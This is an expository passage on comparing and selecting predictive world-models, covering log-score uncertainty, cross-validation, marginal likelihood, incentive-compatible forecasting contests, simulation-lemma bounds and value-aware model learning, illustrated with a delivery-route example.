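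### How many trips a comparison needs

Even on held-out data, the better model may have the lower score after a short test. When B is on time, True scores ln(0.80/0.30) = 0.981 nats higher than Pessimist, and when B is late, True scores ln(0.70/0.20) = 1.253 nats lower. The table gives these differences for each pair of models, along with the number of trips at which the expected difference equals two standard errors.

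| Difference in log score | B on time | B late | Mean | Standard deviation | Trips for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True minus Pessimist | 0.981 | −1.253 | 0.534 | 0.893 | about 11 |
| True minus Optimist | −0.218 | 3.689 | 0.563 | 1.563 | about 31 |
| Pessimist minus Optimist | −1.199 | 4.942 | 0.029 | 2.456 | about 28,000 |

After ten trips, True is ahead of Pessimist unless five or more were late, which has a probability of 3.3%. In the last row, Pessimist has an expected lead over Optimist, but at one trip a day the firm would need nearly eighty years to detect it clearly. If those two were the only candidates, the log score couldn't separate them after a year, and the firm could choose on other grounds, such as which thresholds its decisions involve.

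Optimist leads True after ten trips only if none of them was late, which has probability 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. All ten differences then equal −0.218, so their standard deviation and the estimated standard error are both zero, which makes the wrong model's lead look certain. Ten punctual trips are evidence for Optimist, since they are about nine times as probable under its forecast as under True's, but that ratio is far from conclusive. The standard error fails because it is estimated only from the observed trips, and these include no late ones. Comparing models that differ mainly about rare events requires a test long enough to include some of those events.

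The formula also assumes that the days are independent. If roadworks or weather made B on time or late for whole weeks at a time, seventy days would contain only ten independent outcomes, and the true standard error would be √7 times the calculated one. Averaging the differences within each week and using the weekly averages as the observations corrects this.

### Splits, cross-validation and scoring in sequence

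A single split is the simplest test and the easiest to interpret, because it scores the exact model the firm will use on data that wasn't used to build it. If the held-out days are independent, the ordinary standard error applies. But those days can't be used to fit the model, which matters when the log is short.

Cross-validation uses every day in the log for both fitting and testing. The firm divides the log into *K* parts and fits the model *K* times, leaving out a different part each time and scoring the fit on that part. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each part is a single day. Cross-validation scores *K* slightly different fits instead of the final one, and those fits share most of their data.

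This overlap makes the uncertainty harder to estimate. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2004 proof by Bengio and Grandvalet that no estimator of the variance of a cross-validation score is unbiased in general. The usual standard error treats the differences as independent and is often too small. Sivula and colleagues simulated 2,000 data sets of 128 observations each for several pairs of linear regressions and compared the cross-validation difference with the real difference in predictive accuracy. The usual standard error worked well when one model was clearly better. When the two models made nearly the same predictions, the errors were badly skewed, and the estimated difference tended to be high when the real one was low. In some situations the skew remains however large the data set is. When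 the data contained outliers that neither model allowed for, the estimated difference itself was biased. The method also did poorly on small data sets.

A poorly calibrated standard error does little harm when two models make nearly the same predictions, since either will do, though nobody should then claim to have distinguished a tiny advantage from no advantage. The right response to outliers is to check and extend the models before comparing them. With little data, cross-validation can't reliably detect small differences. All of this weakens the case for switching to a model because it leads by two standard errors in leave-one-out cross-validation, particularly if the log is short or both models fit it badly.

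Cross-validation has a further problem when the order of the days matters. Suppose roadworks make B late from Monday to Friday of one week. In leave-one-out, a model tested on Wednesday has been trained on Tuesday and Thursday, so it can easily predict a late delivery. In use, the planner doesn't have Thursday's data on Wednesday morning. A single split avoids this problem if the held-out period comes last. Dawid's prequential method avoids it for every forecast by scoring each day's forecast before training the model on that day's data.

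*A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (Heckerman, 1996) gives a rule for predicting a yes-or-no event from past cases. In its simplest form, if B has been on time on *h* of *N* days, the next forecast is (*h* + 1)/(*N* + 2). A model that uses this rule, here called Learner, gives 1/2 on the first day and 2/3 after one punctual delivery. If B is on time on eight of the first ten days, the product of Learner's ten probabilities for what happened is 1/495, which gives a total log score of −6.20. True's total is −5.00 and Pessimist's is −10.35. If the firm had instead fitted a single probability to the ten days by maximum likelihood and scored it on the same ten days, that probability would have been 0.80 and its score would have tied with True's. Learner trails True by 1.20 nats because it starts with no data on B and its early forecasts rest on only a few days.

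The prequential score suits an agent that keeps updating its world-model while it works, because it tests the model the way the agent will use it. It is also usually the right choice for time-ordered data. If the agent will freeze the model before use, a final test period matches that use more closely. Cross-validation is better when data are scarce and the order of the cases carries no information.

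### The dispute over marginal likelihood

Learner's 1/495 is also its marginal likelihood, the quantity that Bayesian statisticians traditionally use to compare models. A Bayesian model starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the values its parameters might take. Its marginal likelihood is the probability it gives to the whole data set, averaged over that prior:

*p*(data) = ∫ *p*(data | *θ*) *p*(*θ*) d*θ*.

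Learner's prior is uniform over every chance for B between 0 and 1, which gives eight punctual days and two late ones a marginal likelihood of 1/495. Since log scores add up over a sequence, the logarithm of a marginal likelihood is the sum of the log scores of the model's one-step-ahead forecasts. This is partly why Heckerman can write that a Bayesian doesn't need to hold out data for testing, since the model predicts each case before learning from it.

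Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, showed that the log marginal likelihood is also exactly linked to cross-validation. If the order of the cases carries no information, it equals the average held-out score per case, summed over every possible hold-out size from one case to all of them. For example, suppose B is on time twice and late once in three days. With all three days held out, Learner has no data, so it gives 1/2 each time and averages −0.693. Its average over all the ways of holding out two days is −0.868, and with one day held out it is −0.924. These add up to −2.485, the log of the 1/12 probability that Learner gives to those three days in any particular order. Fong and Holmes also prove that, among sequential scores of this kind, only the log score gives a total that doesn't depend on the order in which a Bayesian model is given the cases.

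The identity also shows why the total is sensitive to the prior. The term with all the data held out scores the prior alone, and a tenth of the terms come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the data. Someone who knows little about a parameter will choose a very wide prior, and a wide enough prior can make the predictions from little or no data, and therefore the total, arbitrarily bad.

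Fong and Holmes demonstrated this with 100 points scattered around a straight line. They compared a constant, a straight line and a quadratic curve. With a narrow or moderate prior on the slope and curvature, the log marginal likelihood was highest for the line. With a very wide prior, it was highest for the constant, at −158.8 against −160.8 for the line. They suggest leaving out the early terms, so that each model trains on a share of the data before scoring starts. With a tenth of the points reserved for training, the line scored highest under all three priors. Reserving more points makes the result less sensitive to the prior, but it also narrows the gaps between the models' scores. With the wide prior, the line's lead over the quadratic shrank from 1.39 to 0.18 as the reserved share rose from one tenth to nine tenths.

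Lotfi and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion. They argue that sensitivity to the prior is not a defect of the marginal likelihood, because it measures how probable the data were under the prior. That makes it the right quantity for comparing hypotheses fixed in advance. For example, general relativity allowed few orbits for Mercury other than the one astronomers saw, so it has a much higher marginal likelihood than rival explanations that could have fitted many orbits. The marginal likelihood can also find a true constraint, such as a symmetry, from the training data alone, where maximum likelihood would always prefer the less constrained model. But someone choosing a model to use needs to know how well it will predict after learning from the data. For that purpose, Lotfi and colleagues propose the conditional marginal likelihood, which is the probability a model gives to the later part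 of the data after learning from the earlier part. This is equivalent to dropping the first terms from the sum of one-step-ahead scores, much as Fong and Holmes do.

Their clearest experiment used a curve made of nine frequencies. The larger model could represent all nine, and the smaller model only three. From 100 noisy points the larger model recovered the curve much better, yet its log marginal likelihood was 28.9, compared with 53.8 for the smaller model. The larger model predicted better once it had seen about 50 points, but its poor early predictions kept its total lower, and the marginal likelihood favored the smaller model until there were 297 points. The conditional marginal likelihood, with 85 of the 100 points used for learning, favored the larger model. Giving the larger model a prior that matched how the curve had been made also solved the problem, because its early predictions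 were then good too.

Lotfi and colleagues then compared 25 neural networks for classifying images. With a narrow prior on the networks' parameters, those with a higher marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate on test images. As the prior widened, this correlation became negative, although the width had little effect on accuracy itself. The conditional marginal likelihood remained positively correlated with accuracy at every width, but the largest networks were partial exceptions because their probabilities were overconfident. These calculations used a rough approximation because exact ones are infeasible for networks of this size. In other experiments, which used marginal likelihood to tune many settings, the conditional version gave better predictions from small training sets, but its advantage shrank as the sets grew.

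*On Bayesian Model Selection*, a reply published in ICLR Blogposts, reports an error in the first version of the image experiments. The code calculated an ordinary held-out score, from networks trained on 80% of the data, instead of the conditional marginal likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues corrected this and answered that the error affected one panel of one figure, that the new results were qualitatively the same, and that most of their other experiments used exact calculations. The wavy curve is one of those experiments, so the case against the full marginal likelihood still stands. It is less clear whether the conditional version improves on an ordinary held-out score. According to the reply, the accidental held-out score tracked test accuracy better than the corrected conditional likelihood did, while the revised paper describes the two as similar.

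The ICLR Blogposts reply also notes that the conditional marginal likelihood lets a model keep learning as it moves through the later data, while an ordinary held-out score keeps the model as it was when training stopped. The conditional marginal likelihood therefore suits a model that will keep learning in use, and the held-out score suits one that won't. Neither is safe with little data. The reply includes a small regression experiment with three models that were all wrong in different ways. The marginal likelihood failed to identify the best predictor, and the conditional version, using half of the data for learning, identified it only after seeing four fifths of the 500 cases.

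This dispute matters for world-models that start out vague and improve with data, as most fitted ones do. An agent that wants to act on such a model from now on has little reason to count the predictions the model made before it had learned anything. The dispute doesn't affect the choice between True, Pessimist and Optimist, which have no parameters to learn, so the marginal likelihood of each is the sum of its log scores.

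### What picking the winner adds

Choosing the model with the best score biases that score upward, because the model may lead through accuracy, luck or both. Suppose ten models are equally accurate and their scores have independent sampling errors of the same size. The best of the ten scores will on average be about 1.5 standard errors above that model's expected score, and the best of a hundred will be about 2.5 above. When models are scored on the same days, their errors are usually correlated, which reduces the bias but rarely removes it.

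The winner may still be the right choice, but the firm should not expect it to do as well in use as it did in the test. A second set of untouched days, used only for the winner, gives an unbiased estimate of its performance, though reusing that set repeatedly would introduce bias there too. Comparing many models also weakens theoretical guarantees. The bounds on prediction error that Lotfi and colleagues discuss get weaker as the KL divergence between the fitted distribution over a model's parameters and the prior grows. Comparing *k* models at once has the same effect as adding ln *k* to that divergence, which is about 4.6 for a hundred models. The common practice of tuning over a continuous range of models removes the guarantee altogether.

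Ranking also changes the incentive to be honest. Suppose two forecasters each state the chance that B is on time on a single day, and the one with the better score wins. If the first honestly states 0.80, the second can state 0.81. Under any strictly proper score, the higher forecast does better whenever B is on time, so the second forecaster wins 80% of the time, whereas an honest 0.80 would have tied. The exaggeration lowers the expected log score by about 0.0003 nats, which doesn't matter to a forecaster who cares only about winning. By the same arithmetic, Optimist beats True in 80% of one-day contests.

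*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes how the winner of a 2017 college basketball contest on Kaggle, a website that runs prediction contests, chose his entry. He explained afterwards that he had modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, and had then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic rule for picking the winner can make honest reporting strictly better than every alternative. Such a rule has only finitely many possible results while a forecaster has infinitely many possible reports, so some dishonest report must do just as well as the honest one.

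The proposed solution is a lottery in which each forecaster's chance of winning behaves like a strictly proper score and the chances add up to one. The mechanism starts from the difference between a forecaster's score and the average score of the others. Forecasters can't affect the others' average, so they still do best by reporting honestly. With two forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, each one's chance of winning is one half plus half the difference between their score and the other's. Dividing each score by the total would also make the chances add up to one, but it would distort the incentive because the total depends on the outcome and on the forecaster's own report.

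If a single day were scored with the Brier score, True would beat Pessimist with probability 0.625 and Optimist with probability 0.519. The second probability is only slightly above one half, but in the ordinary contest Optimist is four times as likely to win as True. Witkowski and colleagues prove that the most accurate forecaster always has the highest chance of winning under this mechanism. They also show that, for one event and two forecasters, no other mechanism that rewards honesty gives the more accurate forecaster a higher chance, under mild conditions.

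A second mechanism runs a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The probability that it selects the most accurate forecaster approaches one as the number of events grows. Honesty is strictly best only if learning the result of one event would not change a forecaster's beliefs about the others. That condition would fail on a road where one late day suggests that the next will be late too. The lotteries also waste much information. To choose True over Optimist with 95% probability, the firm would need nearly 1,900 days of lotteries, compared with about fifty if it added up the Brier scores.

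*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) uses a weaker requirement that allows small misreports. A mechanism is approximately truthful, within a margin *γ*, if a forecaster always does strictly worse by reporting a probability more than *γ* away from their belief.

For three models with fixed forecasts, adding up the scores is clearly better, since none of them can change its forecast to win. The lotteries are worth considering when the candidates come from people or a training process rewarded only for being selected. Suppose the firm compared its models after every trip, kept the winner and made slightly altered copies of it for the next round. The copy that gave B the highest chance would win most rounds, so the models would drift towards certainty even though every score was strictly proper. Much longer tests between rounds would largely prevent this,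 as would carrying forward each model's total score instead of its rank.

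## How far predictive accuracy secures good decisions

Suppose the firm has compared its models on enough held-out days and kept the one with the best log score. It will use the model to choose roads, so it needs to know how much money a shortfall in log score could cost. For a single decision, it can work this out in two steps.

The first step goes from probabilities to payoffs. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|. It equals the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Moving probability from one outcome to another changes the expected payoff by at most the amount moved times the gap between the best and worst payoffs, so

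error in expected payoff ≤ payoff range × total variation distance.

For a yes-or-no event, the distance is |*p* − *q*|. Payoffs on route B range from 0 to 2. Pessimist's forecast is 0.50 from the true distribution, so its estimate of B's expected payoff can be off by at most 1.00, and it is off by exactly that much (0.60 instead of 1.60). Optimist is off by 0.195 in probability and 0.39 in expected payoff.

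For the second step, from the log score to the total variation distance, *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) uses Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the distance by √(KL/2). Pessimist's KL divergence of 0.534 nats gives a bound of 0.517, close to the actual distance of 0.50. Optimist's 0.563 nats gives a bound of 0.531, nearly three times the actual 0.195, because the log score penalizes overconfidence near certainty far more than the payoffs do.

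If a model misjudges every action's payoff by at most *e*, the action it ranks best can fall short of the truly best one by at most 2*e*, since the model may overrate the first by *e* and underrate the second by *e*. Here all three models have A exactly right, so only the error on B matters. B's true lead over A is 0.65, so the ordinary planner chooses correctly with any model within 0.325 of the true probability. Pinsker's inequality guarantees this whenever the KL divergence on B is below 2 × 0.325², or 0.211 nats. Neither false model comes close to meeting this condition. The planner still chooses the better road with Optimist, but only because the model's error favours that road.

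This guarantee is hard to apply because the KL divergence is measured from the score of the true distribution, which the firm doesn't know. A constant forecast of 0.80 scores −0.500 on B whether the road behaves the same every day or does better on weekdays, as in the earlier example. Its KL divergence is zero in the first case and 0.071 in the second, where the best attainable score is −0.429. The firm can learn from a held-out comparison which model is closer to the truth, but not how close it is. Without a separate estimate of how unpredictable the road is, the firm can conclude only that the KL divergence is at most 0.500.

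### Errors that accumulate over many steps

Most agents make a sequence of decisions, each of which affects the situation they face next. In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act for reward, this situation is called the state. A policy's value is its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, a reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by 0.99ᵗ, so the highest possible value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

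The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the error in value when a model is slightly wrong at every step. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount *γ* is 0.99, and the model has the rewards right. Suppose also that, for every state and action, its distribution over the next state is within *ε* = 0.001 of the truth in total variation. In one step, the model can move 0.001 of the probability from a state worth 100 to a state worth nothing, which lowers its value estimate by 0.099 after discounting. The same error can occur at every later step, and the discounted sum is 100 × 0.099 = 9.9. The general bound is *γε*/(1 − *γ*)².

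This slightly overstates the danger because, as Lobel and Parr (2024) point out in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, the usual argument counts the same misplaced probability repeatedly. They track how much the true and predicted distributions still overlap after *t* steps, which is at least (1 − *ε*)ᵗ, and obtain the exact worst case. In their example, the world gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the model adds a 0.001 chance per step of falling permanently into a state with no reward. The true value is 100, and the model's estimate is about 91.

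| One-step error, in every state | KL divergence that guarantees it | Classical bound on value error | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00000002 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.000002 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 990 | 90.8 |

Lobel and Parr also show that an agent following the policy that is optimal in the model loses at most twice the value error, or about 18 out of 100 in the second row. Errors in the rewards matter much less. An error of 0.001 in every reward changes the value by at most 0.1, because it doesn't change which states the model predicts.

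The second column is discouraging because the square root in Pinsker's inequality means that cutting the one-step error to a tenth requires cutting the KL divergence to a hundredth. When two forecasts are very close, the variance of their log-score difference is about twice its mean. Distinguishing the true model from one with a KL divergence of 0.000002 at two standard errors would therefore take about four million observations of a single state and action, and few agents will ever have that much data. The table gives worst cases, in which every error points the same way. Real errors often partly cancel, but a held-out score can't show that they do.

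### Why an average over test data is not enough

The lemma assumes that the one-step error is small in every situation. A good held-out score is a much weaker condition because it averages over the situations in the test data. Suppose one trip in a thousand in the firm's log used route B. Pessimist's average total variation distance over that log is 0.0005, half the error allowed in the second row of the table, and its average KL divergence is about 0.0005 nats. Yet its prediction for B is off by 0.50, and a planner needs that prediction to decide whether to switch to B.

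Jiang gives a version of the lemma that requires only that the error be small on average over the states and actions the evaluated policy would visit. If the true model is among the candidates and there is enough data, maximum likelihood training makes the KL divergence small on average over the data, and by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance is small too. If the policy visits no situation more than *C* times as often as the data do, its average error is at most *C* times the average over the data. A policy that always takes B visits B a thousand times as often as the firm's log does, so the bound on its error is 1,000 × 0.0005, which is the full 0.50.

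Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, quote another form of the guarantee. It adds two terms, one for the model's average KL divergence on the data and one for how far the new policy departs from the policy that collected the data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a similar two-part bound. At a discount of 0.99, the policy term in Wei and colleagues' version stays below 10 out of 100 only if the two policies are almost identical. If the new policy always takes one particular action in some state, the old policy must have taken a different action there no more than about once in eight million times. Wei and colleagues object that the aim is usually to improve on the old policy quickly. A bound that is small only when the policy barely changes doesn't help much with that.

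Jiang's chain of reasoning also depends on the log score. Many practical systems predict a single next state and minimize the squared distance to what happened, which need not reduce the total variation distance at all. Suppose B takes 20 minutes on four days in five and 70 minutes on the fifth, and the deadline is 45 minutes. The best single prediction by squared distance is 30 minutes, so a planner using it would predict that B is never late. Jiang thinks the use of squared distance explains why learned models have a reputation for compounding errors, although in theory their errors grow no faster than those of methods without a model. Squared distance is a reasonable measure when nearby states have similar values, as in many mechanical control problems, but a deadline can give nearby arrival times very different values.

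### Objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) made the first systematic study of this gap in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, naming it for the mismatch between the model's training objective, likelihood, and the agent's objective, reward. They collected 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, and compared each model's likelihood with the reward a planner earned by using it. On data from expert runs, the planner tended to earn more with models that had higher likelihood. This relation weakened as the data covered more of the state space, and there was no clear trend on data that represented the whole space.

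That last result is less damaging to likelihood than it looks. The models learned from data gathered in the planner's own runs, so they predicted poorly over much of the state space, but many of those states never arise when the planner is in control. An average over all states still counts the errors there. A test set can therefore mislead by including too many irrelevant situations as well as by leaving out relevant ones.

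In another of their experiments, they took a cart model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for small changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood on held-out data from the planner's own runs. One altered version earned 98 and had a slightly higher likelihood. Its planned controls closely resembled the original's except for a small difference at one point in the run. So a model can score well on average, even on data from the planner's own runs, and still nearly halve the reward. The search was adversarial, and ordinary fitting doesn't look for such models. But a planner also searches, and it favours whatever the model overrates. Wei and colleagues describe this exploitation of model errors as a common reason why policies perform worse than expected.

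Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training data near the best trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but performance fell when all the data lay too close to that trajectory, because the model then had no data on what happens after a small deviation. The method also requires the best trajectory in advance, which is normally what the agent is trying to find.

Later work has mostly looked for remedies. Wei and colleagues found 46 papers that proposed one and sorted them into four families. The first reweights the data or the returns to match the policy in use. The second derives the model's and the policy's objectives from a single problem of probabilistic inference. The third trains the model and policy together by passing the reward signal back through the planner. The fourth and largest trains the model to be accurate about value rather than about the world. Wei and colleagues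 also cite evidence from 2023 that further gains in model accuracy improve performance less and less.

### Modelling only what matters for value

The case for that last family rests on limited capacity. A camera on the van records leaves, shadows and number plates along with the traffic, and a model of fixed size that maximizes likelihood will use its capacity on whatever makes up most of the data. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) proves how bad the resulting decisions can be. In its example, an agent chooses between two options. Each option produces a yes-or-no reward followed by ten yes-or-no details that are irrelevant to the decision, and the model has only one probability per option to cover all eleven. The first option gives a reward with probability 0.8, and each of its details is "yes" with probability 0.1. For the second option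 the figures are 0.3 and 0.9. Maximum likelihood sets each option's probability to the average over the eleven, which is 0.16 for the first option and 0.85 for the second. The agent therefore picks the worse option every time and gets 0.5 less reward on average, however much data it has.

Value-aware model learning avoids this by penalizing a model only for errors in the value it predicts. The loss is the squared difference between the average value of the next state under the model and in reality. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the same idea to define when two models are equivalent. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions that assign a value to each state if, for every policy and every function in those sets, they give the same immediate reward plus discounted average value one step later.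 The paper argues that nothing else about a model matters if the agent will use it only with those policies and functions.

This criterion is stricter than reward-tracked selection. Acting on Optimist earns as much as acting on True, but Optimist overstates what B pays, so it isn't value equivalent to the real road. However, a value-equivalent model need not resemble the world. A model in which B pays exactly 1.60 on every trip predicts the average correctly, although no trip pays 1.60, and its log score would be minus infinity after a single delivery.

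There is evidence that value-aware training works when model capacity is limited. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) reports that value-equivalent models can outperform conventionally trained ones of the same capacity. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on 1,000 small random decision problems, using models too simple to represent them fully. Except in nearly deterministic problems, a corrected value-aware loss reliably gave smaller errors in value than minimizing the KL divergence did. These tests used one fixed policy and a known reward function, the conditions that best suit the method.

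The model that contains only "B pays 1.60" fails when the task changes. If the payment on B falls to 1.1, True still gives the right answer, but this model can't give one because it doesn't separate the chance of arriving on time from the payment. It also can't help the planner with the 0.9 floor, who needs the chance of a late delivery, not the average takings. A strictly proper score on arrivals avoids both problems because it covers the whole range of decision thresholds, but some of the model's capacity then goes to thresholds that may never matter.

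### How value-aware losses can favour the wrong model

The other objection concerns the losses people use, the best known of which comes from MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning with a learned model. In practice nobody can compute the average value under the real world, so the usual losses compare a single value drawn from the model with one observed in reality. Voelcker and colleagues prove that when the model is probabilistic, this adds a penalty equal to the variance of the model's predicted value. The loss can then be lower for a model that is too certain than for the correct one, even with unlimited data.

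On route B, the model draws a payment of 2 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and the road independently pays 2 with probability 0.80. The squared difference is 4 when the two disagree and 0 when they agree, so the expected loss is 4(0.8 − 0.6*p*). This is 1.28 for True and 0.81 for Optimist, and it is lowest at *p* = 1. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the improper linear score again, turned into a loss and rescaled.

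The correction that Voelcker and colleagues propose is to draw at least two values from the model for the same situation, estimate their variance, and subtract it. On route B the variance is 4*p*(1 − *p*), and subtracting it leaves

4[(*p* − 0.8)² + 0.16],

which is four times the Brier score. True now comes first with 0.64, ahead of Optimist with 0.79 and Pessimist with 1.64. In this small case, repairing the value-aware loss turns it back into a strictly proper score.

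Jiang gives a counterexample for a two-step task. The first step leads at random to one of two places. In one, turning left gives a reward of 1 and turning right gives 0, and in the other the rewards are reversed. A false model predicts that the first step always leads to a third place, where either turn gives a reward of 1/2. When the data come from random turns, the false model has the lower expected loss, 1/4 compared with 1/2 for the true model. The best policy turns according to where it is and earns 1, but the false model predicts that it earns 1/2. Jiang also shows that in worlds without randomness, the loss eventually favours the true model, but the data needed may grow exponentially with the number of steps. This is because the loss tests a model on whole sequences of actions, and when each action is chosen at random from two, a given sequence of twenty occurs about once in a million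 attempts.

MuZero-style training has a further flaw when it uses the same loss to learn the value of each state. *λ-models* (2023) had already pointed out that in a random environment this produces wrong values even if the model is perfect. After a van takes B, it is either on time and worth 2 or late and worth nothing. The loss compares the value of a state drawn from the model with that of a separately drawn real state, so it is lowest when both outcomes are valued at the average, 1.60. The values then no longer distinguish a late van from a punctual one, so they can't help anyone decide how to react to a late van. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend the corrected loss for the model and a standard method for the values.

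Their larger experiments, on seven tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs, only partly support this. The correction clearly improved MuZero-style training on the humanoid tasks but made less difference on the dog tasks. Models that predict a single next state avoid the variance problem, and one such model did best overall on the humanoid tasks. The value-aware agents also needed an extra term to make progress on the humanoid tasks. This term trains the model to predict its own encoding of the next state, so the most successful value-aware systems in these tests still did some ordinary prediction.

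### Predicting which option will win

Lee and colleagues go further and drop the model of the world. They consider an agent that writes machine-learning programs and has to decide which ones are worth hours of computing time. One approach is to have a language model predict how each program would run and then choose. They instead propose a "World Reward Model", which takes the task and the candidate programs as input and directly outputs the probability that each would score highest.

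Lee and colleagues' main theorem is that a selector which first predicts the run can't beat the best possible direct selector with the same inputs. The prediction adds no new evidence because it is computed from those inputs. Any selector's expected reward is a weighted average of the candidates' expected rewards, so it can't exceed the largest of them. An accurate world-model also reaches this maximum. Lee and colleagues note that the theorem compares decision rules, not networks of equal size. It doesn't establish which approach gets closer to the maximum with a given network and amount of data.

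They also bound the loss in accuracy from imperfect training. If the direct selector's expected log score is *ε* below the best possible, it picks the winner less often than the best selector does by at most √(2*ε*). This follows from Pinsker's inequality, and again guaranteeing a small loss requires a very small shortfall, since 0.01 nats allows a loss of about 14 percentage points.

Lee and colleagues trained a selector called ForeCritic on 5,000 pairs of programs that had been run. On 12,438 held-out pairs, it picked the better program 79.4% of the time. The same network scored 54.5% before this training, and general-purpose language models scored 53% to 62%. They put ForeCritic into three existing agents and tested them on ten tasks. The average time per task fell by a factor of 4.4 to 7.5. Two agents kept nearly the same average score and the third rose from 0.527 to 0.607, although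 each figure rests on one run per task. A fast selector that was right on only 56% of pairs lowered the scores of all three agents.

These results show that learning from real outcomes helps a great deal, but not that predicting the reward beats predicting the world, because none of the other judges had been trained on the 5,000 executed pairs. A fair comparison would have used a world-model trained on the logs of those same runs, and Lee and colleagues say they would have liked to compare training signals at matched scale. The held-out pairs were also close to the training data. All 26 tasks appeared in training, and accuracy was 71.5% on the 501 pairs where both programs were new.

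ForeCritic also uses a proper scoring rule, since it is trained with the log score to predict which program wins. Likewise, in the construction with ten irrelevant details, maximum likelihood on the reward alone recovers 0.8 and 0.3 and picks the right option. These cases show the need to choose carefully what a small model has to predict. The target must also suit the decision. Lee and colleagues compare a program that always scores 0.60 with one that scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise. The second wins more often, but its average score is only about half as high.

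### What competence over many goals requires

How much a narrow model gives up depends on how many different things the agent will have to do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, approach this from the other end. They start with an agent that acts well and ask what it must know. The agent receives goals made of up to *n* successive sub-goals, possibly with alternatives, and for every such goal its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best achievable. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then calculate each transition probability *P* in its environment, with an error of at most

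√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

In the proof, the agent must choose between incompatible goals. A delivery agent, for example, might have to commit in advance either to "at most *k* of the next hundred trips on B arrive on time" or to "more than *k* do". As *k* rises, a competent agent switches from the second goal to the first at about *k* = 80, and the probability of an on-time trip can be estimated from that switching point. With *n* = 100 and perfect performance, the estimate is off by at most 0.057. If the agent succeeds half as often as the best possible agent, the estimate is still within 0.08, which is accurate enough to rule out both Pessimist and Optimist.

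Earnings on the two routes at one price show only whether an agent puts B above or below 0.475. Behaviour reveals much more in the theorem because each value of *k* sets a different threshold. For the same reason, the theorem does not support selection by reward on a single task. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

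The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe every state and reach it from any other, and that the environment's probabilities never change. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues still recovered the probabilities with a low average error from agents that failed some goals completely, so the requirement to do well on every goal may be stricter than necessary. The theorem also shows only that the policy contains this information, not that the agent uses it to plan. The guarantee is also weak for rare events. For an accident with probability 0.001 and *n* = 100, the permitted error is 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so an agent could be highly competent by this standard without having any useful information about the accident.

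*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) weakens several of the assumptions. Its agents may choose at random, may see only part of the state, and need to perform well only on average over a set of tasks. The tasks are bets on what will happen after a given series of actions. Nayebi proves that when the bets are even and the agent sees only part of the state, its behaviour doesn't in general reveal the probabilities, however well it bets. For example, an agent relying on True and one relying on Optimist would both always bet that B is on time.

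An agent's choices between a bet on B and lotteries with different chances of winning reveal the probability it assigns to B. Take ten lotteries with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. An agent that relies on True prefers the bet on B to eight of them, one that relies on Pessimist to three, and one that relies on Optimist to all ten. Dividing by ten gives estimates of 0.8, 0.3 and 1.0. Optimist's error now leads its agent to choose badly, because the agent turns down the lotteries at 0.85 and 0.95, which both have a better chance of winning than the bet on B really has.

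As Nayebi notes, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions that its tasks never test. When the set of policies and value functions is small, many false models are equivalent to the true one. As the set grows to include more prices, floors and goals, fewer false models are equivalent, until only models with the right probabilities are left. Value equivalence is therefore a safe substitute for accuracy when the tasks will stay the same. A firm whose van will run the same two roads at the same prices for years can use the narrow kind of model. If the firm expects new customers, it has reason to pay for the accurate one.

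## When the agent's own actions decide which data are scored

The held-out comparisons relied on a log that showed how road B ran every day, whichever road the van had taken. Few agents have such a log. A delivery firm usually learns whether a road was running on time by sending a van along it, so the planner's choice of road, which depends on the world-model in use, determines which predictions get tested. If the firm follows a few simple rules, a false model still has little chance of outscoring the true one, but it can stay in use if it is never tested.

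### What a shared log still guarantees

Suppose the firm scores all its models on the same trips, and the planner chooses each road using only what happened on earlier trips. The likelihood ratio is the product, over all trips in the log, of the probability a false model gave to the outcome divided by the probability True gave to it. Its logarithm is the false model's lead over True in total log score.

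The planner's choice of road can't change the expected value of this ratio. If outcome *i* has true probability *q*ᵢ on the chosen road and the false model gives it *p*ᵢ, the expected factor for that trip is

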